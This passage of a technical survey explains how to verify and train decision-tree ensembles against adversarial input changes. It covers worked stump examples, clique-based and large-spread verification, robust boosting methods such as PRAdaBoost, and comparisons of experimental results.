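With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the attacker has to decide which thresholds are worth crossing. Suppose three stumps use three different features, the total before the attack is 7, and the ℓ1 limit is 0.1:

| Stump | Distance to its threshold | Fall in the total if crossed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 5 |
| Second | 0.05 | 4 |
| Third | 0.05 | 4 |

Crossing the first stump's threshold lowers the total more than crossing either of the others, both in absolute terms and per unit of distance. But it leaves too little budget to cross another threshold, so the total only falls to 2. Crossing the other two thresholds instead uses the whole budget and lowers the total to −1, which changes the prediction.

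Choosing which thresholds to cross within the attacker's budget is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use it to prove NP-completeness for sums of stumps. For an ℓp norm, an item of weight w becomes a stump on its own feature with its threshold at distance w^(1/p), and a weight limit of C becomes an attack budget of C^(1/p). The sum of the stumps' outputs starts at D, the value the knapsack has to reach, and crossing a threshold lowers the sum by the item's value.

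The printed proof has two small errors at the boundaries. A knapsack worth exactly D brings the total to 0, but the attack succeeds only if the total is below 0. The proof also places attacked features on their thresholds, which does not count as crossing them under its definition of a stump. The theorem still holds because, with whole-number values, starting the total at D − ½ fixes the first error and sending ties to the right fixes the second.

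The ℓ0 norm avoids this difficulty because it counts every changed feature equally. The attacker finds the largest fall that each feature can produce, then changes the features with the largest falls, up to the allowed number.

For the other norms, Wang and colleagues also give a fast approximation that divides the budget into small steps. It goes through the features one by one and records the lowest total the attacker can reach with each number of steps. It rounds in the attacker's favour, so it can fail to certify a safe input but never certifies a vulnerable one. In tests with an ℓ1 budget and ensembles of 20 stumps, the error it computed was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact one on all five data sets. The approximation was 40 to 120 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

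### Bounding each tree separately

For deeper trees, the per-feature method fails even under a box. If a tree votes −1 only when two features are both at least 0.55, neither feature has a worst value of its own. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst reachable leaf of each tree and add up the results. For an input x of class y, coded as −1 or +1,

min over x′ in U(x) of Σₜ y·fₜ(x′) ≥ Σₜ [min over x′ in U(x) of y·fₜ(x′)]

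If the right-hand side is above 0, the input is safe. Otherwise, it may or may not be safe. The calculation visits each leaf only once, so it is fast enough to use during training.

The bound is loose because it allows a different x′ for each tree. In the two-stump example, it uses an x′ of at least 0.55 for the first stump and one below 0.45 for the second. This gives a bound of −2, while the true worst total is +1. The gap can grow with the size of the ensemble. With 100 copies of the same pair, the bound is −200 and the true worst total is +100. The exact per-feature method finds the true worst total in both cases, but for deeper trees a tighter bound requires checking which leaves the same x′ can reach.

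### Leaves as points in a graph

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph to find the worst input. Each leaf that the attacker can reach is a point in the graph, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another.

If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point. A single input can therefore reach all the leaves in a clique with one leaf from each of the K trees, and the attacker must find the clique with the worst total. In the two-stump example, the graph has three lines. The missing line would join the two leaves with votes of −1, which is the pair the tree-by-tree bound relies on.

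Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, an exact search takes time proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees of eight leaves and two features, nᴷ is about 10⁹⁰ and (2Kn)ᵈ is about 2.6 million. The second number is much smaller because all the thresholds together divide a space with few features into relatively few cells, and inputs in the same cell reach the same leaves. The second bound does not help with digit images, which have 784 features.

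For larger problems, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups, often pairs. They list every possible combination of leaves within each group, take the worst one, and add up the results to get a bound on the ensemble's worst case. They can then treat each group as a single tree, with its combinations as leaves, and repeat the process on larger groups. The bound never gets worse from one level to the next, and it is exact once all the trees are in one group. It is valid at every level, so a user can stop early.

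The bound depends on which trees are grouped together. In the ensemble with 100 copies of the two-stump pair, grouping each first stump with a second stump gives the true worst total of +100, while grouping identical stumps gives −200, no better than the tree-by-tree bound.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with the mixed-integer program and with an attack that only observes the model's outputs. The table gives average ℓ∞ sizes for ordinarily trained boosted models, and the time per input:

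| Data set | Smallest change the attack found | Exact smallest change | Proven safe size | Time, exact | Time, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Forest cover type* | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics)* | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| MNIST* | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

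In the rows with an asterisk, the exact averages cover only 50 inputs instead of 500, so those comparisons are less precise. Even so, the proven sizes are much closer to the exact values than those found by the attack. On the web-spam data, the attack alone would make the model seem about 35 times as robust as it is.

The same method works for any box, including one with unequal sides. For example, one can test whether a single pixel can change a prediction by letting that pixel take any value and holding the others fixed. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, where overlaps between pairs are not enough, Wang and colleagues also compute the distance from the input to the box that all the leaves in a clique share.

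### Ensembles built for fast checking

Another approach restricts training to ensembles that are easy to check. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) propose "large-spread" ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2ε apart. The two-stump example violates this condition, because its thresholds are 0.1 apart and 2ε is 0.2.

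An attacker who can move a feature by at most ε in either direction can then cross thresholds on that feature in only one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. For a majority vote among m trees, with m odd, the checker finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest.

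Suppose the smallest successful attacks on four of five trees are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09, and the fifth tree is safe. The attacker must succeed on three trees. Attacking the first three takes a total change of 0.09 under ℓ1, about 0.054 under ℓ2 and 0.04 under ℓ∞. Apart from sorting the trees, the computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

Boosted trees are harder because their leaves have different values. An attacker might prefer a small change with a small effect in one tree and a large change with a large effect in another. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking large-spread boosted ensembles is still fast under ℓ∞. The tree-by-tree bound is exact because no feature can affect two trees at once. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the problem remains NP-hard. This follows from the knapsack construction, whose stumps all use different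 features and so form a large-spread ensemble.

Ordinary training rarely produces such ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary random forests broke the rule, apparently because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds. Their algorithm therefore trains more trees than it needs and adds them one at a time, starting with those that conflict on the fewest features. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards a tree if this fails. To build larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each.

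They report that checking takes seconds, and that the ensembles are more robust than ordinary ones but somewhat less accurate when there is no attack. For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues report checks up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods for ordinary ensembles.

The condition severely limits the number of trees when ε is large. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, at most five trees can use it. With ten such features, the ensemble could have at most 50 trees, even if each tree used only one feature. The four data sets in the 2023 paper have between 254 and 784 features, which allows far more trees than a typical table of customer data would.

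### Verifiers in use from 2024 to 2026

The mixed-integer program is still used. Gerlach and colleagues ran it in 2025 with SCIP, an open-source solver, and found that the running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees.

Another exact approach uses an SMT solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with arithmetic. The user writes the trees as nested "if … then … else" expressions and asks for an input that violates the desired property. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists. For the two stumps, it would prove that no x between 0.4 and 0.6 has a total of at most 0. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this approach to check whether models of sideways ground movement in earthquakes obey physical rules. It also cites a tool that combines mixed-integer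 and SMT solving to test the sensitivity of ensembles with up to 800 trees.

Other tools answer a wider range of questions. VoTE, designed for safety-critical systems, repeatedly divides the input space into smaller regions. Veritas, introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), can check properties other than robustness. No tool is clearly the best overall, because they were built for different questions and the number of trees is a poor measure of difficulty without their depth.

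Much of the recent progress comes from checking many inputs to the same model. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) compares the full mixed-integer search with one restricted to a small set of relevant features. On a random forest for the forest-cover data, the full search took 5.6 hours. The restricted search used 5.6% of the features and took 13 minutes, but it had a false-negative rate of 10.7%, so an input isn't proven safe when this search finds no attack. A mixed version that runs the full search when necessary took 51 minutes. On the HIGGS data, the mixed version had to run the full search for 81.5% of the inputs and saved almost no time.

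Methods can be combined in a similar way to measure adversarial accuracy. A fast attack can identify many vulnerable points and a quickly computed bound can certify many safe ones, leaving only the rest for an exact solver. If the solver runs out of time, the result is a range. Suppose 700 of 1,000 test points are provably safe, 200 are misclassified either already or after an attack, and 100 remain undecided. The adversarial accuracy then lies between 0.70 and 0.80, and reporting only one of these figures would hide the uncertainty.

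## Training forests and boosted ensembles against the attack

Three stumps for the ten-point example each have an adversarial accuracy of 0.8 at ε = 0.1. Each misclassifies two points, with or without an attack:

| Stump predicts class 1 if | Misclassified points |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 is at least 0.41 | D, E |
| Feature 1 is at least 0.59 | F, G |
| Feature 2 is at least 0.50 | C, H |

At most one of the three stumps misclassifies any given point under attack, so their majority vote classifies all ten points correctly under attack. No single stump has a better robust score than the one at 0.59, but three copies of it would still get F and G wrong. Combining the most robust individual trees therefore doesn't always produce the most robust ensemble.

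The attacker needs one input that changes the sum of the votes, and the worst input for one tree may be harmless to another. A majority vote is wrong only if at least half of its trees are wrong at the same input, so its robust error is at most twice the trees' average robust error. This guarantee is weak because the vote can be less robust than any of its trees. If one tree fails on points 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and a third on 1 and 3, their vote can fail on all three. To do better, a learner has to consider how the trees' votes combine.

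### Adding attacked inputs at every round

In adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues attack the current model before each round. They add the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the original training set and grow the next tree on the combined set. Their original training set contained 11,876 images of the digits 2 and 6. The attacker could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels to any value, which the researchers considered too few to make a 2 look like a 6. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, but never more than 24,000 images at a time.

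Generating 11 million attacks requires a fast method. An exact solver can take up to an hour per input, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues, and at that rate the attacks would take more than 1,200 years. Kantchelian and colleagues instead pass through each tree once and record which changes to a single pixel would lead the input to each leaf. They add up each change's effects over all the trees to find the most damaging one, and repeat this until the attack has used its budget.

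The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4, and its test error was slightly lower than the ordinary model's. As noted earlier, it seemed harder to fool under ℓ0 but was easier to fool under the other norms. One likely reason is that an ℓ0 attacker can move a pixel across its whole range. The altered images then teach the model to rely on many pixels, but give it no reason to keep its thresholds away from common pixel values. Two simple models illustrate the difference. The table gives the smallest change that alters the prediction for an image in which all the relevant pixels are 0:

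| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stump with its threshold at 0.5 | 1 pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote of 101 stumps on different pixels, with thresholds at 0.001 | 51 pixels | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The second model easily withstands an attack on 28 pixels, but an attacker who can brighten every pixel very slightly defeats it.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. Boosting never changes earlier trees, so only the later trees learn from the later attacks, and the fragile trees from the first rounds remain in the model. A neural network avoids this problem because training exposes the whole model to new attacks throughout.

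Suppose the first tree for the ten points is the natural stump, with votes of −2 and 2, and later rounds add the three stumps from the start of this section, with votes of −w and w. If the attacker moves D to 0.55, the natural stump votes 2, the stump at 0.41 votes w, and the other two vote −w each. The total is 2 − w, so the model is safe only if w exceeds 2. Later trees can compensate for a fragile early tree only if their combined vote outweighs its vote.

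Fragile early trees may explain why adversarial boosting is not more effective, but they should also be a weakness under ℓ0, so they don't explain why the result depended on the norm. Andriushchenko and Hein tested the same approach with ℓ∞ attacks, training each round on equal numbers of original and attacked points. This reduced the robust test error under ℓ∞ on seven of eight data sets. The mismatch between the norms was therefore probably the larger problem in the digit experiment.

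Andriushchenko and Hein object more generally to training on attacked inputs. An attack finds a damaging input, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss at that input is only a lower bound on the robust loss. The learner can reduce this lower bound while a stronger attack still succeeds. They argue that minimising an upper bound makes more sense when a tight one is available, as it is for trees.

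A learner can also retrain the whole model, which removes the fragile early trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes a 2026 version that uses random search to find damaging changes of up to 0.3, adds altered inputs equal to 25% of the training set, and trains a new random forest or XGBoost model. XGBoost's accuracy on unaltered data fell by only 0.001. On a phishing data set, however, the forest was already moderately robust, and retraining made it less robust against medium-sized changes. The paper proposes using a smaller ε for such models. The altered inputs are also created before the new model is trained, so they do not target its thresholds.

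### Robust splits in XGBoost and random forests

Chen and colleagues make each tree robust from the first round. They change only the score that XGBoost uses to choose a split, replacing it with the lowest score among the four placements described earlier. The method therefore remains compatible with XGBoost's other features.

This also means that XGBoost still calculates each point's slope and curvature from the model's output at the unaltered input. If the natural stump were the first tree, with votes of −2 and 2, all ten points would have an absolute slope of about 0.12. The second tree would therefore weight A and E equally, even though the attacker can flip the prediction for E but not for A. Robust splitting makes each new tree more robust, but it does not give extra weight to the points that the existing trees leave vulnerable.

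The same split score works in a random forest. In their forest experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled half of the data and half of the features. Vos and Verwer likewise build forests from GROOT trees. The random samples help the trees make different errors, as the three stumps do. A forest of those three kinds of stump classifies all ten points correctly under attack if each kind makes up less than half of the forest.

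Forest training does not enforce this condition, because each tree is grown independently. If every tree could use only one randomly chosen feature, about half of the stumps would use feature 2, and the vote on C and H could go either way. Adding trees would make the vote less random but would not change the expected share of stumps that use each feature.

### Finding the best stump to add

Andriushchenko and Hein take the existing ensemble into account when they add a new member. For boosted stumps and an ℓ∞ attacker, they can do this exactly, because a new stump on feature j affects only the worst total on j. Their update works as follows:

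1. For each training point of class y, coded as −1 or 1, find the lowest value of y times the votes on each feature other than j. Add these values to get C.
2. For a candidate threshold η, find the lowest value that the attacker can reach with the existing votes on j. Do this separately for positions below η, which gives h_left, and for positions at or above η, which gives h_right.
3. Let the new stump output a on the left and a + w on the right. If the attacker can reach both sides, the point's worst total is C + y·a + min{h_left, h_right + y·w}. If only one side is reachable, only its term counts.
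4. Find the a and w that minimise the sum of the losses at these worst totals.
5. Repeat for all thresholds and features, and add the best stump.

Step 4 is a convex problem, for the same reason as with a single stump. Step 2 takes most of the time because it is repeated for each of the n points at up to 2n thresholds per feature. Each repetition finds the lowest votes among T stumps, which takes time proportional to T log T, so the total for one feature grows as n²·T log T. With 1,000 points and 100 stumps, that is roughly 660 million operations.

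Suppose the natural stump, with votes of −2 and 2, is already in the model, and the learner considers a second stump at 0.41 that votes 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Point D belongs to the class coded −1, and the attacker can move it anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55:

| Position of D | Natural stump | New stump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| From 0.41 up to 0.50 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
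| 0.50 or above | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The worst total for D is 1, which gives an exponential loss of e¹, or about 2.7. Treating the stumps separately would add the votes 2 and 1 and overstate the loss as e³, or about 20. No position of D produces both votes.

The exact update never increases the robust loss on the training points, because a stump with two votes of 0 would leave the loss unchanged. Andriushchenko and Hein's candidate thresholds, just outside x − ε and x + ε for each point, cover every case for the first stump on a feature. For later stumps on that feature, the loss can also change at the thresholds of earlier stumps, which may be missing from the list. For example, a new stump with reversed votes can cancel an earlier one completely only if both have the same threshold. The update may therefore not be globally optimal, although Andriushchenko and Hein describe it that way. Even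 if every update were optimal, adding the best stump each time would not necessarily produce the best ensemble.

### Adding trees by lowering an upper bound

The exact method does not extend to deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein train them on the tree-by-tree bound from the previous section. For each point, the existing trees have a bound G̃ᵢ, which stays the same while the next tree f grows. With the exponential loss, the new tree should minimise

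Σᵢ exp(−G̃ᵢ) · max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of exp(−yᵢ·f(x′))

The first factor acts as a weight. After a natural stump with votes of −2 and 2, A has a weight of e⁻² (about 0.14) and E has a weight of e² (about 7.4). The next tree therefore concentrates on points that the attacker can already cause to be misclassified. Robust splitting in XGBoost does not do this.

The learner grows the tree greedily from the root. At each node, it uses all the points that an attacker could send there, so a point that the attacker could move to either side of a split goes to both new nodes. For each threshold, the learner finds the two leaf values that minimise the robust loss at that node. The computation for one feature can grow as n², compared with n log n in XGBoost.

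A split can reduce the loss at its own node while increasing the loss of the whole tree, as in TREANT's seven-point example. Suppose points P and Q can both reach a node, where their losses are 5 and 1. A split there changes these losses to 1 and 3, so their sum falls from 6 to 4. But if P can still reach another leaf where its loss is 5, its loss under attack stays at 5, and the tree's total loss for the two points rises from 6 to 8.

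Andriushchenko and Hein correct this by pruning the finished tree from the leaves upwards, using the bound for the whole tree. Even if only the root split remains, the learner can choose its leaf values so that the bound does not rise. This guarantees that each new tree reduces the upper bound on the robust training loss, provided that the root split improves on adding no tree.

The guarantee also holds if the learner multiplies a tree's leaf values by a factor α between 0 and 1, as boosting software usually does to avoid overfitting. The bound is convex in the leaf values, so the scaled tree achieves at least a fraction α of the full tree's reduction in the bound.

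The bound also limits the number of training errors under attack. The exponential loss is at least 1 whenever the attacker can get a point misclassified, so if the bound adds up to 50 for 1,000 points, at most 50 of them are vulnerable. The guarantee leaves several other things unproved:

- The new tree may not be the best one, because the learner grows it greedily.
- The true robust loss can rise while the upper bound on it falls.
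- The bound may stop well above its lowest possible value, and the guarantee does not specify how quickly it falls.
- The guarantee covers the training points only, so new inputs need their own verification.

In practice, training against the bound also tends to make it tighter, because training penalises any harmful combination of votes, even an impossible one. With stumps, the bound is exact if all the stumps on a feature favour the same class to the right of their thresholds, because moving a point in one direction is then the worst change for all of them. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained stumps on the bound, the robust test error equalled the bound on seven of eight data sets. Training took about a quarter as long as with the exact loss.

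With more than two classes, they train a separate ensemble to distinguish each class from the rest. This loosens the bound further, because it lets the attacker choose a different input against each ensemble.

### Reweighting points in PRAdaBoost

AdaBoost, an earlier form of boosting, gives each tree one vote of adjustable size and each training point a weight. Guo and colleagues adapt it to an ℓ∞ attacker in PRAdaBoost (Provably Robust AdaBoost). All the weights start at 1, and each round has three steps:

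1. Grow an FPRDT tree that tries to minimise the total weight of the points the attacker can get it to misclassify. Let r be this weight as a share of the total.
2. Give the tree a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − r) / r), so a more robust tree gets a larger vote.
3. Multiply a point's weight by exp(α) if the attacker can fool the new tree on that point, and by exp(−α) otherwise.

Training stops if r exceeds 0.5. In the ten-point example, using stumps as the trees, three rounds are enough:

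| Round | Split | Errors under attack | Weighted error r | Vote α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1 at 0.59 | F, G | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Feature 1 at 0.41 | D, E | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Feature 2 at 0.50 | C, H | 0.071 | 1.28 |

After the first round, F and G have a weight of 2 and the other points have a weight of 0.5. Choosing the same stump again would give a weighted error of 0.5, so the learner chooses another. In this example, the reweighting makes the stumps differ, whereas in a random forest that depends on chance. In the final vote, at most one stump is wrong about any point, and the largest vote, 1.28, is smaller than the other two combined, so the adversarial accuracy is 1.

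Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the share of training points that an attacker can get the final vote to misclassify. Their slides give it as

robust training error ≤ exp(−2 Σₜ (0.5 − rₜ)²)

where rₜ is the weighted error in round t. One can derive this bound by following the weights. If the attacker can make the ensemble misclassify a point, the votes against its class are at least as large as those for it at some input. Choosing the worst input for each tree separately cannot help the point, so its final weight is at least 1. The number of errors is therefore at most the total weight. Each round multiplies that total by 2√(r(1 − r)), which is at most exp(−2(0.5 − r)²).

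If every tree has a weighted error of at most 0.4, the bound is exp(−0.02T) after T rounds. With 1,000 training points, it falls below 1/1,000 after 346 rounds, so no training errors can remain. The bound is often loose. After the three rounds in the example, it only guarantees a robust error of at most 0.44, while the actual error is 0.

The theorem requires each tree to do better than chance under attack. Guo and colleagues do not prove that FPRDT will always find such a tree, and sometimes none exists. At ε = 0.3, the conflicting pairs among the ten points limit any model's adversarial accuracy to 0.5, so r is at least 0.5 in the first round. Even one conflicting pair prevents the robust training error from reaching 0, so the trees' advantage over chance must eventually shrink.

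PRAdaBoost and Andriushchenko and Hein's method use the same relaxation, and with the exponential loss they also weight the points the same way. PRAdaBoost is simpler because each tree has a single vote size, so the time per round grows only as n log n. It also has a convergence rate. Andriushchenko and Hein's method can adjust the value of each leaf, but it guarantees only that its bound falls.

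### Cost-aware training for security data

The cost-aware boxes of Chen, Wang and colleagues set wider limits for features that are easy to change. Wider limits produce larger ambiguity sets, so splits on these features tend to have worse robust scores. The learner therefore favours features that are hard to manipulate, provided they also separate the classes.

The attacker's limits can change which model is best. Suppose the attacker in the ten-point example can change feature 1 by only 0.01, but feature 2 by 0.4. No point can then cross the natural stump's threshold, so its adversarial accuracy is 1. But the attacker can now make the stump on feature 2 misclassify every point. On D, E, F and G, one of the other two stumps is also wrong, so the adversarial accuracy of the three-stump vote falls from 1 to 0.6.

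Chen, Wang and colleagues also change how the learner searches for the worst placement of the ambiguous points. The learner assigns them one at a time, sending each to the side that makes the split's score worse. The method works with any split score, and they implemented it for XGBoost and scikit-learn's random forests.

In the earlier example with slopes of 1 and −1, the four placements missed the true minimum of 0.2. Assigning the points one by one, starting with those that cannot cross, finds it. But this method can also fail. In the subset-sum example with slopes of 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, assigning the points in ascending order of slope gives a score of 3.75, while descending order gives the true minimum of 0.

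Chen, Wang and colleagues report that their algorithm found a better solution than the four placements in 93% of cases on average. Finding these solutions takes more computation, because the learner must place every ambiguous point for each candidate threshold instead of combining a few running totals. The training method itself provides no bound on the ensemble's robust loss.

### Large-spread ensembles and distributional robustness

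The tree-by-tree bound is exact under an ℓ∞ attacker for the large-spread boosted ensembles that Calzavara and colleagues studied in 2024, so training on that bound would minimise the true robust loss. But the large-spread condition excludes some useful ensembles. At ε = 0.1, it requires thresholds on the same feature to be more than 0.2 apart, which is impossible for the two stumps on feature 1 in the opening example because one threshold must be above 0.40 and the other no higher than 0.60.

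Distributionally robust methods guard against a set of distributions instead. They often measure how close a distribution is to the training data with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the training points have to move to produce that distribution. The points therefore share a budget, so the attacker can move a few of them far and leave the others alone.

Suppose the average movement on feature 1 in the ten-point example may be at most 0.01, a total of 0.1. The attacker can move D, E and F across the natural stump's threshold using about 0.09 of that total. The remaining 0.01 is enough to move a fifth of G's probability, since a distribution can split a point's probability between locations. The stump's accuracy falls to about 0.68, compared with 0.6 when every point can move by 0.1.

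For support vector machines and other models with suitable convex losses, duality can turn this worst-case problem into an ordinary convex one. Vidal and Ferry write in their 2026 survey that this does not work for decision trees. They describe a 2023 method that trains an optimal classification tree against shifts in the distribution. The solver repeatedly finds a tree, looks for the worst shift against it, and adds that shift to the constraints. This method produces a single tree. Extending it to boosting would require the learner to account for both the budget shared between points and the votes of all earlier trees.

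## What experiments show about robustness, accuracy and cost

Most experiments on robust trees report adversarial accuracy at a fixed ε, mean distance, or certified error. The mean distance is the average size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a point. The certified error is an upper limit, computed by a verification method, on the share of points that an attacker can get misclassified.

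### Measures that disagree

The same models can rank differently on these measures. The table compares three models for the ten-point example: the natural stump, the stump on feature 2, and the two-level tree that splits on feature 2 first and then on feature 1 at 0.59 or 0.41. The mean ℓ∞ distance covers only the points a model classifies correctly.

| Model | Mean distance | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
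|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural stump | 0.194 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stump on feature 2 | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two-level tree | 0.194 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.1 the two-level tree is the best of the three, but its mean distance is the same as the natural stump's. In the natural stump, points far from the threshold, such as A, offset points very close to it, such as E. The stump on feature 2 has the highest mean partly because the average leaves out C and H, which it misclassifies. Counting them as distance 0 lowers its mean to 0.24.

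With that convention, the mean distance over n points equals the area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against ε. A point at distance d counts as correct for every ε below d, so it adds d/n to the area. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* bases its Robustness Index on part of this area, defining it as the average adversarial accuracy for ε between 0 and 0.3.

Vos and Verwer reject the mean distance because it assumes that an attacker can change every feature equally easily. This is really an objection to the ℓ∞ norm, and it also applies to their own experiments, which allow a change of 0.1 to every feature.

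All these measures depend on how the tester looks for the worst input. Attacks can miss it and verification bounds can be too cautious, so for any ε

error found by an attack ≤ true robust error ≤ certified error

A weak attack therefore overestimates a model's robustness, and the overestimate may be larger for some models than for others. Chen and colleagues measured boosted models for the digits 2 and 6 with both an exact solver and an attack that only observes the model's output. For the natural model, the attack found a mean distance of 0.168, when the true value was 0.064. For the robust model, the values were 0.406 and 0.315. Robust training increased the true distance by a factor of 4.9, but the factor calculated from the attack's results was only 2.4.

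A weak attack can even reverse the robustness ranking of two models. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested a random forest and an XGBoost model on phishing data with ZOO, an attack that estimates the slope of the model's output from small changes to each feature. XGBoost scored 0.980 on the Robustness Index and the forest 0.915. Under Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use slopes, XGBoost scored 0.362 and the forest 0.793. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps did not lower XGBoost's score, because the model's output has flat regions with no slope to estimate.

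Exact verification covers only the sampled test points. Calzavara and colleagues argue that a model can be robust at those points and vulnerable at very similar ones. They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires robustness at inputs around each test point. In the two-level tree, E is safe at ε = 0.1 because it can rise only to 0.58, but a similar customer at 0.50 could rise to 0.60 and cross the threshold. If the model must also be robust at every input within 0.02 of a test point, C, E, F and H all fail, and the tree's score drops from 1 to 0.6. For ℓ∞ boxes, this is equivalent to testing at ε = 0.12, so a simple precaution is to report results for an ε slightly larger than the one used in training.

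### The first comparisons, 2019 to 2021

Chen and colleagues trained natural and robust models on the same data. They then attacked up to 100 correctly classified test points on small data sets and up to 5,000 on larger ones. The table covers the cases where they computed exact distances.

| Model and data | ε in training | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, robust | Distance, natural | Distance, robust |
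|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 0.2 | 0.747 | 0.688 | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 0.2 | 0.929 | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Boosted, breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Boosted, diabetes | 0.2 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Boosted, cod-rna | 0.2 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
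| Boosted, ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Boosted, digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The distance rose in every case. It grew almost fivefold on the digits, whose pixels suit thresholds unusually well, but only by about a fifth on ijcnn1. The single trees also became harder to fool under ℓ1 and ℓ2, although the training had targeted ℓ∞. On diabetes, for example, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 0.065 to 0.204.

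Vos and Verwer measured adversarial accuracy instead. They trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 data sets, with ε = 0.1 and five-fold cross-validation. The "four placements" column gives the results for their version of Chen and colleagues' fast approximation.

| Data set | Natural | Four placements | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.340 | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Breast cancer | 0.341 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
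| Parkinson's | 0.174 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Sonar | 0.049 | 0.336 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| Banknotes | 0.930 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.762 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.559 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.766 |

Robust training made a large difference on some data sets and none on others. The robust methods differed much less from one another. GROOT's lead of 0.003 over TREANT is negligible, since scores on a single data set vary by up to 0.1 between folds.

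A large improvement in adversarial accuracy can still leave a model useless. In the sonar row, GROOT scores 0.432, almost nine times the natural tree's score. A model that always predicts the more common of the two classes would score higher, at least 0.5, because changing the input cannot change its prediction.

Andriushchenko and Hein reported certified errors, which are upper bounds on the error rate under any attack within the stated ε. Their boosted trees had a certified error of 12.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, it was 23.2% at ε = 0.1. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 74.7% at ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes would give an error of 90%, so the guarantee there was better than chance but modest.

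### FPRDT and the problem of scale

Guo and colleagues compared single trees on 18 two-class tasks, half of them based on images, with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. The mean adversarial accuracies were:

| Method | Mean adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| FPRDT | 0.780 |
| Single tree trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's loss | 0.750 |
| ROCT | 0.734 |
| GROOT | 0.723 |
| Chen and colleagues' heuristic | 0.653 |
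| Ordinary tree | 0.292 |

FPRDT did significantly better than GROOT on 15 tasks and tied on three. Some of its largest leads were on image tasks, such as one pair of CIFAR-10 classes where it scored 0.688 and GROOT scored 0.485. These results fit the argument that FPRDT gains from counting errors across all the leaves. The comparison with ROCT and TREANT is less even. Guo and colleagues limited these two methods to depth 4 because they need so much computation, and did not limit the others. They also count 16 wins over TREANT, but 13 of these are tasks where TREANT produced no result within 12 hours. On the five tasks TREANT finished, FPRDT won three, tied one and lost one.

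For ensembles, Guo and colleagues report that PRAdaBoost clearly outperformed methods without provable robustness. It was better than or comparable to the provably robust methods, and took less time.

Results from different papers are hard to combine, even when they use the same method, data and ε. On the banknote data at ε = 0.1, GROOT scored 0.943 in Vos and Verwer's experiment and 0.541 in Guo and colleagues'. The tree settings differed, but the gap is most likely due to the scale of the features. Guo and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.1 is 5% of the range. Vos and Verwer don't mention rescaling in their preprint. If they kept the original units, 0.1 would be a tiny change in some features and a very large one in others.

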